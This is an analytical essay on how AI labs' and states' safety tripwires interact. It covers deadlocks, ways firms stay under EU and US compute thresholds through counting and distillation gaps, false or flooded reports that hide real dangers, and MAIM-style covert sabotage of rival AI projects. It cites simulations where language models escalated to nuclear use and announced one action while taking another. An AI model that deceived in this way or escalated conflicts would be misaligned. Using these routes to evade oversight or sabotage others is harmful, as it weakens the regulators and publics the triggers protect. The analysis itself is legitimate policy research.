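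By analogy, a short pause at one lab could cause a change that lasts after the lab restarts. Suppose a government changes suppliers only when its current one stops, and it moves its defensive work from Lab A to Lab B during a one-week pause at Lab A. After Lab A restarts, the government stays with Lab B until Lab B pauses, even if it preferred Lab A all along.

### Why most routing works anyway

The Internet works reasonably well despite all this, perhaps partly because of business habits. Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, found restrictions that each operator can follow alone and that together guarantee a stable result. An operator should never rank a route through a partner or provider above one through a paying customer, and should rank routes over backup links last. Customers and providers must also form a hierarchy, so that no network is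 indirectly its own provider. The guarantee still holds when links break or policies change.

Operators already had commercial reasons to do most of this. Gao and Rexford thought this might explain why persistent switching had not yet occurred on the Internet. In the case of the stuck route, the larger network would have returned to the main link if it had known that its customer's route used a backup link and had ranked the route accordingly.

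They preferred these restrictions to a public registry of every operator's policies. Many operators would not want to reveal their policies or keep the entries up to date, and even if the registry were complete, a set of policies that passed its checks could become unstable after a link failed. The same objections apply to the registry of planned responses that Mengesha proposes for AI labs and governments, although checking the entries would be far easier with so few parties.

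Routing is kept stable partly by a hierarchy among networks, in which customers pay providers. AI labs have no obvious equivalent, since the leading ones compete as equals and watch one another. If Lab B's rule depended on Lab A but Lab A's depended on no one, there would be no loop and the pair would always settle, but Lab B would have to accept being the follower.

### Telephone features that work only when alone

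Telephone companies had a similar problem within a single product. From the 1960s, they added optional features such as call forwarding and call waiting to their computer-controlled exchanges. A feature could work in its own tests but fail when a customer combined it with another.

*FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) describes a phone feature called Call ASAP. When the subscriber's phone and the phone of the person they want to reach are both free, the feature calls the subscriber, then the other person, and connects them. If any step fails, it waits a short time and tries again. Suppose Alice and Bob both use it to reach each other. As soon as both phones are free, Alice's feature calls Alice while Bob's calls Bob. Each feature's second call then fails because the other person's phone is busy, and both features try again at about the same time. This can repeat indefinitely, even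 though both people want to talk and both phones are free between attempts.

Two labs could keep stopping and restarting if each were willing to run only while the other was paused. This arrangement is stable when either lab is running and the other is paused. But if both were paused and reviewed the situation on the same day, both would restart, see the other running, and stop again. A difference of a day or two in their review schedules would be enough to let one restart first.

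Such conflicts were common. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) looked at eight ordinary telephone features, which form 28 pairs. Engineers had documented interactions in 20 of the pairs, 37 in total. A set of n rules forms n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so ten labs and governments with one rule each would have 45 pairs to check, and an eleventh would add ten more. Telephone features all act on the same call, but many of these pairs of rules would probably have no connection.

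Zave emphasises that some interactions are useful, and that people may disagree about which ones. For example, if a customer has two features for handling a busy line, a priority rule can deliberately let one override the other. When one lab's stop makes another lab check the same danger, that interaction is often good too.

Griffeth also describes a problem with signals that have several meanings. Briefly pressing the hook on a telephone could start a new call, add someone to the current one, switch between two callers or drop the last person added, depending on which features were active. The network usually avoided confusion by turning one feature off. A lab's restart can also be ambiguous. Anthropic might resume because it had made its model safe or only because it had lost its lead. A second lab that resumes whenever Anthropic does would restart in either case, although only the first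 is a reason to think the danger has passed.

### Four conditions for deadlock

Computer scientists studied deadlock because programs that share a machine can block one another. In *System Deadlocks* (1971), Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani set out four conditions that must all hold for deadlock to occur. They noted that the problem is logical and can arise outside computing, as when four lines of cars around a city block each stop the next from moving.

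Suppose Lab A has booked the only qualified testing team but needs a secure data centre to run the tests. Lab B's stopped training run occupies the data centre, and Lab B can't continue until the same team has tested its model.

| Condition | In the example |
|---|---|
| Only one party at a time can use each resource | The team can test one lab's model, and the data centre has room for one lab |
| Each party keeps what it has while it waits for more | Lab A keeps the team, and Lab B keeps the data centre |
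| Nobody can take a resource away | Both labs have firm contracts |
| The waits form a loop | Lab A waits for Lab B, which waits for Lab A |

Removing any one condition prevents the deadlock. Coffman and colleagues describe ways to remove each of the last three. A program can request all the resources it needs at once, but some may then sit idle for a long time. It can release what it holds when it can't get the rest, which works well if it can save its progress. Or every program can request resources in the same fixed order, so that no loop can form.

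Labs should be able to escape resource deadlocks fairly easily, because a lab can usually save a training run, clear the machines and continue later. A deadlock is harder to escape when each lab is waiting for the other to restart. Each then needs a decision that only the other can make, and a government that can order a lab to stop will usually have no power to order it to restart.

### Can people talk their way out?

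The biggest weakness in any comparison between AI tripwires and network protocols is that lab executives can notice they are stuck, call each other and rewrite their rules, while routers follow their settings until someone changes them. This makes endless switching less likely than deadlock, because two labs that had stopped and restarted together twice would surely ask why before doing it a third time.

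A lab can change its own rules fairly quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its rules between February and July 2026, about five weeks apart on average. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. No other company has to agree. If two labs are each waiting for the other to restart first, either can end the deadlock by dropping that requirement and restarting, which lets the other follow.

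Five weeks is short compared with a six-month wait, but it is about three times as long as OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September 2026. It would be far too long for automatic triggers that act on one another within minutes. If labs ever linked such triggers, the triggers would behave much more like routers, at least until someone intervened.

Renegotiation can also recreate the deadlock. Lab A may offer to drop its condition once Lab B has dropped its own, and Lab B may make the same offer. Each then waits for the other to change its rules instead of waiting for it to restart. Either could go first, but the simplest change is to delete a safety condition, and a lab that does this alone may look reckless to regulators and its own staff. Ending the deadlock by deleting conditions also leaves the labs with weaker rules.

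People also have to notice that they are deadlocked. Repeated switching is obvious, but two labs that are stuck look much like two labs that are being careful. To tell the difference, someone would have to know what each lab was waiting for. Competitors may hesitate to discuss that because coordinating their pauses could violate antitrust law, as Alaga and Schuett warn.

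## How actors exploit mismatched triggers

Labs can get stuck even when everyone follows the rules in good faith. A company that studies the rules closely may also find ways to profit from the differences between them. The evidence for this in AI is uneven.

| Strategy | Who gains | Seen in AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Staying under a threshold or outside its territory | A company near the threshold | Yes for chips, not known for training runs |
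| Catching up during a rival's pause | The labs behind the one that paused | Predicted only |
| Rushing to finish before a trigger applies | A company that is nearly ready | Yes for chip purchases, not known for models |
| Setting off or suppressing someone else's alarm | A rival, or a lab with something to hide | Predicted only |

### Staying below a threshold or outside its territory

Compute thresholds are the easiest to stay under, because a company decides how much computing power to use. Three laws now have one.

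| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, in operations | Over 10²⁵ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| What counts | Almost all computing that adds to the model's abilities | Original training and later modifications | Same as California |
| Who has the full duties | Providers of models on the EU market | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same, if the model has a link to New York |
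| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |

The EU figure was unchanged in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the amended law. The American figures come from the legal texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's governor signed an amended version of the RAISE Act in March that closely follows California's law. Crossing any of these thresholds brings duties to test or report, but doesn't by itself stop a training run.

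Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 30 trillion tokens of text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough formula for many large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The result is 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations. This is nine times the EU threshold but 10 percent below the American thresholds, so only the EU law covers the model.

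The counting rules can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose the company also spent 2 × 10²⁵ operations generating its own private training data. The EU guidelines count those operations, even for data the company threw away, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. The American laws don't mention them, so the company could argue that its total is still 9 × 10²⁵, while a regulator could argue that the company has crossed the threshold. The EU guidelines also accept estimates with a 30 percent margin of error. A company could honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold, when the true figure was 1.1 × 10²⁵.

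A model can also be covered by California's rules but not the EU's. If a California lab trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and uses it only for its own research, SB 53 applies. If the lab is a large developer, it must also send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use. The EU's duties mostly depend on whether a model is put on the European market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this can include internal use that is essential to a product or service for others. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that models kept in-house are exempt.

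All three laws have a gap for distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Under the EU guidelines, the computing used to train the larger model doesn't count towards the smaller one's total. A distilled model could therefore use 6 × 10²⁴ operations and stay under every threshold, even if it learned from a model far above them. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, according to JD Supra, but the amended definitions leave them out. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. California's law has no such provision, though a state department must recommend updates to its definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

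The gain from avoiding a threshold also varies by jurisdiction. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million.

A company can't avoid the EU law by moving a data centre abroad, because the law still applies if the model is offered to European customers. New York's law applies only if the company develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in the state. To escape either law, a company has to give up customers. Crossing a border therefore makes most sense for work that has no customers yet, such as a training run.

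No developer is publicly known to have shrunk or moved a training run to avoid one of these laws. A company that wants to compete at the frontier can hardly stay under the EU threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Smaller companies just below the threshold have more temptation to shrink or move their training runs.

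Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has openly designed products to stay under a legal limit. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing power with very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with slower connections. The sales were legal, and the government took about a year to tighten the rule.

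### Catching up while a rival is paused

If one lab's trigger fires and its rivals' triggers don't, the rivals can use the pause to catch up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the argument that dominated the 2026 debate on pacing, or deliberately slowing, AI development. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Invented scores show the structure, with Lab A's score first:

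| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B slows down, Lab A scores 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If Lab B races, Lab A scores 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Lab A therefore races either way, and so does Lab B, so each scores 1, when each would have scored 3 if both had slowed down.

The employees who signed the open letter on pacing wrote that no lab could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Amodei wants an antitrust exemption so that labs can coordinate on safety, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. Such an exemption could help American labs slow down together, but it wouldn't bind Chinese labs. Axios reports that US labs and policymakers fear losing the lead to China.

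*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil, and worse models and algorithms to steal.

How much this helps depends on how much followers copy. Suppose a follower makes one month of progress each month, 60 percent from its own research and 40 percent from copying the leader. If the leader pauses for six months and the copying stops at once, the follower still gains 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 months on the leader, compared with six months if it had kept its full pace.

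The copying probably wouldn't stop at once, though. A lab that pauses training usually keeps selling its existing models, and a follower six months behind can still learn plenty from them. The follower might lose almost nothing in a six-week pause. The counter-argument is therefore stronger for long pauses than for short ones. It is also stronger for followers that rely on distillation than for close rivals such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which do much of their own research.

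Some proposals by Lifland and colleagues would leave rivals with material to copy. The simplest is a temporary pause that could require labs to use all their computing power to run models for customers. Another would reserve perhaps a quarter of a lab's computing power for safety work and require the lab to publish nearly all the resulting code and outputs. The publication rule is meant to discourage labs from passing off other research as safety work, but it would also let rivals read the results.

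Some evidence suggests that copying happens. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. But nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of any follower's progress comes from copying, and no lab is known to have sped up because a rival paused. The fear that a lab would lose ground by pausing and the reassurance that its followers would slow down too are therefore both still predictions.

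### Rushing to finish before a trigger applies

Companies may be tempted to launch a model before a rule's start date, just as they may be tempted to keep it below a threshold. Under the EU AI Act, companies that put a general-purpose model on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to bring it into compliance. Models launched on or after August 2, 2025 had to comply immediately. The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, so in practice launching early protected companies from fines for about an extra year.

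That protection can extend to later versions. The European Commission generally treats everything a provider builds from the same large pre-training run as one model. A company that released an early version in July 2025 could therefore keep improving it under the later deadline, as long as it didn't start a new pre-training run.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days after the cutoff. If the extra time for earlier releases had been decisive, companies should have hurried to launch in July. One release is weak evidence, but it suggests that OpenAI's other reasons for choosing a date mattered more.

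New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), later than California's. A lab would still gain little by rushing out a model in December to avoid New York's transparency report, because California already requires nearly the same one.

Buyers of AI chips have rushed to order them before a rule changed. In August 2023, the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new US export controls. The orders included about 100,000 A800s, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the existing limit. The United States restricted the A800 that October.

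Buying chips early is easier than finishing a model early, since a buyer only needs money and a willing seller. Rushing a training run could mean skipping tests or accepting a worse model. To do either, the company has to see the trigger coming, as traders do in the stock market's magnet effect, when they rush to trade before an expected halt.

Companies may instead wait if they expect a rule to loosen. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its threshold, but that the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. A company with a model at 3 × 10²⁵ operations might delay its European launch to avoid the extra duties if it expected the threshold to rise to 10²⁶.

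Advance notice makes a rush easier to spot. A provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU threshold, which can be before training starts. Officials can't get such early notice of most dangerous capabilities, because a lab may not know what a model can do until after training.

### Navinder Sarao and the flash crash

Navinder Singh Sarao, the trader who was spoofing on the day of the 2010 flash crash, worked from his parents' house in west London. His software placed large fake orders to sell E-mini futures. Other traders and their programs reacted to the orders as if many people wanted to sell, which tended to push the price down. Sarao profited by trading on the price changes.

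US authorities charged him in 2015. According to the CFTC's complaint, his fake orders on May 6, 2010 were worth $170 million to $200 million and at times made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders waiting in the market. He made about $879,000 that day. In 2016, he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing and agreed to give up $12.8 million in illegal profits. In 2020, a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

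Prosecutors established that he deliberately faked a signal and made money from it. They also said his orders helped create the imbalance that led to the crash, but he pleaded guilty, so no trial tested that claim.

Many researchers doubt that Sarao contributed much to the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin reconstructed it in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017) and concluded that his spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused it. The mutual fund's $4.1 billion sale was more than twenty times as large as his fake orders. Sarao had also spoofed on many days when nothing unusual happened, and he switched off his program about five minutes before futures stopped falling. The government's best reply is that his orders had weighed on the market for over two hours before the fund started selling, so the market was already fragile.

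If Sarao did contribute to the crash, he didn't need to intend it or know how close the market was to crashing. The same fake orders could be almost harmless on most days but dangerous on a day when other traders' programs were about to stop buying.

### Could a false report halt a rival lab?

Nobody is known to have faked an alarm to stop another AI lab, so this part of the comparison is only a prediction. Sarao's method worked because placing and cancelling an order cost him almost nothing. Filing a false report about a rival's model also costs little, but officials usually have to act on the report before anything stops.

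A saboteur would gain little from formal channels in the United States. The public can report serious incidents under both the California and New York laws, but the state offices must review only developers' reports and "may" review the public's. Neither law requires a pause in response to a report, and New York's gives private parties no right to sue over violations.

In the EU, a company that builds products on another company's model can file a complaint with the Commission, which can demand information, test the model and eventually have it recalled. A rival that was also a customer could file such a complaint, but it would have to give reasons that the Commission found convincing.

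An informal warning to officials may get faster results than a formal complaint. In June 2026, Amazon's warning about the Fable 5 jailbreak led within days to the model being withdrawn for nineteen days. Nothing suggests Amazon acted in bad faith, since the weakness was real and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. But a less honest company could learn that calling officials privately works better than complaining formally.

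Officials could disprove a false claim about a jailbreak fairly easily by trying the technique themselves. A claim that a rival had hidden a dangerous incident would take longer to check, and even a week's pause could matter during a product launch. The American laws offer only partial protection, because their bans on materially false statements about catastrophic risks cover only what developers say about their own models. Defamation or fraud law might cover false claims about a rival's models, but a court case would probably end long after the pause.

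A staged incident would be more convincing than a report, because investigators would find real evidence of a failure. It would also be riskier, because whoever arranged it would probably have to break the law and the investigation might lead back to them. Rules that stop work unless staff can quickly rule out a false alarm are the most vulnerable to staging, but at OpenAI such a rule pauses a particular activity rather than the whole company. States might accept more risk than companies and could resort to outright sabotage.

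Suppressing an alarm could be as valuable as setting one off. Suppose an office receives 20 reports a year, 5 of them about real dangers, and has time to investigate 10. If it can't tell them apart in advance, it will catch 2.5 of the real ones on average. If someone sends 30 more false reports, that average falls to one. This would help any lab that had something to hide, whoever sent the reports. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), so investigating false reports would leave it much less time for real dangers.

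Vague rules are harder for outsiders to exploit, since a rival can't easily fake a signal without knowing the threshold. But vagueness also suits the lab that wrote the rule. Mengesha argues that companies resist written triggers because ambiguity preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

Rivals could also exploit Anthropic's commitments that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic were delaying a model because it had a clear lead, a rival could release Anthropic from that duty by exaggerating its own progress, or keep Anthropic waiting by hiding its progress while it caught up. Hiding progress requires no fake evidence, and labs already keep much of their work secret for commercial reasons, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether a quiet rival was exploiting the rule.

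## Retaliation triggers between states

A company that wants to stop a rival's AI project has to persuade an official to act or find a rule that applies, but a state can sabotage the project directly. Some strategists expect powerful states to do this if a rival comes close to dominating the world through AI, and they think the threat of sabotage alone could hold back the most dangerous projects.

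### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In the best-known version of this idea, *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a state watching a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. The watching state therefore has a reason to disable the project before it is finished, and a rival that expects this has less reason to start. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers, and they also recommend it.

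*Superintelligence Strategy* especially aims to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely. Its example is 10,000 copies of a research system, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year.

States would respond in steps:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones |
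| Covert sabotage | Secretly spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often, stealing the model |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. To keep the standoff stable, they want each side to know what the other is ready to do. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, agreeing not to fortify them, and allowing inspections. The agreement not to fortify would resemble the limits the United States and the Soviet Union placed on their missile defences in 1972.

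*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, stresses that MAIM is pre-emption rather than retaliation. This makes false alarms harder to avoid, because a state that wants to prevent a superintelligence has to attack before one exists, so it always acts on a forecast. A state that retaliates can wait for the first explosion, as Podvig says Russia does under its standard procedure.

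No state is publicly known to have declared such a trigger. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks why nobody has seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Some sabotage may have gone unnoticed, because a good covert attack looks like an ordinary technical fault.

Nobody prominent in the debate is known to want an automatic trigger. Hendrycks and colleagues leave the decision to national leaders. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would rule out an automatic missile strike on a data centre, but it might not rule out software that secretly sabotages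 a training run.

### Objections and replies

MIRI's critique sets seven conditions for successful deterrence. Two are that the rival can't reach its goal without crossing the red line, and that the other side can monitor the line. MIRI doubts that MAIM meets either. AI systems are taking over research gradually, so a state can keep taking steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation on their own is a clear enough red line, and that even a vague one can deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. But hackers who black out a country know what they have done, whereas a lab that slowly automates its research may not know when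 it has crossed a line. Anthropic and OpenAI define that line differently, and a foreign state would find it even harder than the lab itself to tell when the lab had crossed it.

States may also struggle to see what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's designers admit. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect, and it needs inspections to detect it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair point, but it doesn't help a state decide when to attack.

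MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it. Developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja think there would be time for repeated attacks, since a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence in most projections. They also think large data centres will remain exposed to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build.

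Some critics doubt that any state could get far enough ahead to justify an attack. In the 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney note that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

Sabotage may also fail to deter even if it would work. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it. If sabotage succeeds 70 percent of the time, a state that carries on still has a 30 percent chance of keeping its project, while a state that stops has none. To make stopping the better choice, the rival has to threaten something besides the project, which brings both sides closer to war. Hendrycks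 and Khoja answer that MAIM would still help, because a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would reveal its intentions.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show why nuclear deterrence doesn't carry over to a race for human-level AI. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if it gains at least

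V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

where I is the cost of the strike, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance of destroying the rival's weapons before it can retaliate. If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 50 percent chance of success must gain at least 102, and one with a 10 percent chance must gain at least 910. The more certain the retaliation, the safer it is for both sides to wait. In the AI race, the loser has no way to retaliate, and if the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers as well. Waiting therefore offers no protection. Sabotage could make the race harder to win, but RAND's objection would still apply.

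In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney (2025) reviews the arguments on both sides and estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it would attack hard enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it attacked, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen. The result would be 15 percent if each estimate were 10 points lower and 39 percent if each were 10 points higher.

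The dispute was still open in late 2026, since no state had publicly tested the threat. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that researchers disagree widely on how likely a preventive war is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a RAND team at the low end. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, a centre of AI chip production, more likely to end in war.

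### From a safety announcement to a strike

A lab's tripwire could start a conflict between states. Hendrycks and colleagues reject voluntary pauses partly because militaries want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a pause. A lab's list of dangerous capabilities therefore also describes what a foreign military would want. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking, it explained why the model needed strong safeguards, but also announced that an American company had a powerful new means of attack.

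Suppose Lab A is in State X, whose main rival is State Y.

1. Lab A announces that a model has crossed its top threshold for hacking. It pauses some work and moves the model to more secure computers.
2. State Y's analysts assume that State X's military will soon have the model, if it doesn't already. Patell and Guest quote research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power.
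3. State Y orders its hackers to break into Lab A's power and cooling systems, in case it later decides to attack.
4. State X discovers the hackers but can't tell whether they came to spy or to destroy. It moves the project to a guarded military site and stops Lab A from publishing anything more about it.
5. State Y can no longer see what the project is doing. It suspects a bid for dominance and fears that it will soon be too late to prevent one.

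Lab A's test was accurate and its announcement was honest, but State Y mistakenly treats the move to a military site as independent evidence. Suppose State Y first puts the chance of a bid for dominance at 10 percent. If it thinks a project with that aim is three times as likely as an ordinary one to lead to such an announcement, the chance rises to 25 percent. If it thinks such a project is also four times as likely to move to a military site, the chance rises to 57 percent.

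But State X moved the project because it had found State Y's hackers, and it would probably have moved an ordinary project too. If the chance of a move after a break-in is 80 percent for a bid for dominance and 70 percent for an ordinary project, State Y's estimate that the project is a bid for dominance should rise only from 25 to 28 percent. Its analysts could easily get this wrong, because intelligence agencies often keep hacking operations secret even from analysts in their own government.

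Only the first step is known to have happened. Less than four weeks after Astra's Critical rating, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

### Why silence can be worse

Lab A could have avoided alarming State Y that day by saying nothing. But if labs usually disclose dangerous capabilities, a rival can be somewhat reassured when they announce none. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that Lab A reaches such a capability. If Lab A would disclose it 90 percent of the time, a year without an announcement leaves about a 1 percent chance that it is hiding one. If it would disclose it only 30 percent of the time, the chance is about 7 percent. Secrecy would therefore make State Y more suspicious in every year without an announcement. If spies then uncovered a hidden model, the concealment would look like evidence of hostile plans.

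Openness helps less if a lab announces what a model can do but not who can use it. State Y most wants to know whether State X's military has access, and Lab A may not be free to say. Even if Lab A denied it, State Y might not be convinced.

A lab that follows its own safety rules could also give a rival state a reason to act sooner. Those rules require stronger security for more capable models, which keeps out thieves but makes the models harder for a rival state to watch or sabotage. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for this reason. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep models away from terrorists while leaving projects open to attack by major powers, but it isn't clear that a lab could do both.

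### Nuclear alerts that reacted to each other

During the Cold War, the political scientist Paul Bracken warned of a similar spiral in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983). Each superpower watched the other's forces closely, so if one put its forces on alert, the other might do the same, and the first could take that response as a sign of an attack. Bracken compared the danger to the mobilisations that preceded the First World War.

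Scott Sagan's study of real alerts, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), describes one from the Cuban missile crisis. In late October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. This automatically set off alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the wrong alarm, which sent pilots to nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

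Two days later, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters to protect it. Because of the alert, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy the next day that such a plane could be "easily taken for a nuclear bomber". The alert had made an unrelated navigation error much more dangerous.

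In October 1973, the United States raised its alert level to discourage the Soviet Union from sending troops to the war between Israel and its neighbours. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who worked with the leadership during the crisis, later wrote that the alert puzzled Soviet leaders and that they decided not to answer it with one of their own. The cascade ended because the Soviet Union chose not to react. As far as is publicly known, the two countries never had all their nuclear forces on the highest alert at the same time, so nobody knows whether Bracken's full spiral would have happened.

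### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a nearly automatic retaliation trigger called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. It was meant to launch Soviet missiles even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. The journalist David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing partly on Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Soviet nuclear command systems.

According to these accounts, Perimeter allowed a launch only if the leadership had activated it during a crisis, sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the bunker had lost contact with the leadership. A small crew deep underground could then launch rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a version with no crew but rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in use, but little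 is publicly known about the current version.

Perimeter combined a quorum rule with a final human decision, and it may have made a mistaken launch less likely. Yarynich argued that a leader who received an unclear warning could activate the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible if the attack was real. MAIM creates the opposite pressure, because a state that waits may lose its chance to act. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so the system could reassure Soviet leaders but couldn't deter the Americans.

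### Wargames and simulated crises

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Yuna Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame that tested how machines might affect such a crisis. Human players managed a crisis in East Asia in which both sides relied heavily on autonomous weapons. Some players switched their systems to autonomous mode to show resolve, and the machines' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. A single exploratory game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen.

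In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same language model run eight invented countries in a 14-turn simulation. All five models they tested escalated at times, even in scenarios that began without a conflict. In rare cases, a model used nuclear weapons.

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) pitted newer models against each other in 21 nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played a national leader, who could announce one action and take another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when each side found the other's threats credible. No model surrendered or made a major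 concession.

This is bad news for MAIM, which depends on credible threats making a rival back down. But 21 games are too few to measure rates precisely. If each game had an independent 85 percent chance of nuclear use, at least 20 of the 21 would include it about 15 percent of the time. Models playing a fictional leader also face no real consequences, and newer models may behave differently. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis. The models and experts had broadly similar overall strategies but differed significantly in the particular actions they chose. The simulations are therefore better evidence about the risk of giving such decisions to language models than about what Trump or Xi would do.

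### What might interrupt the sequence

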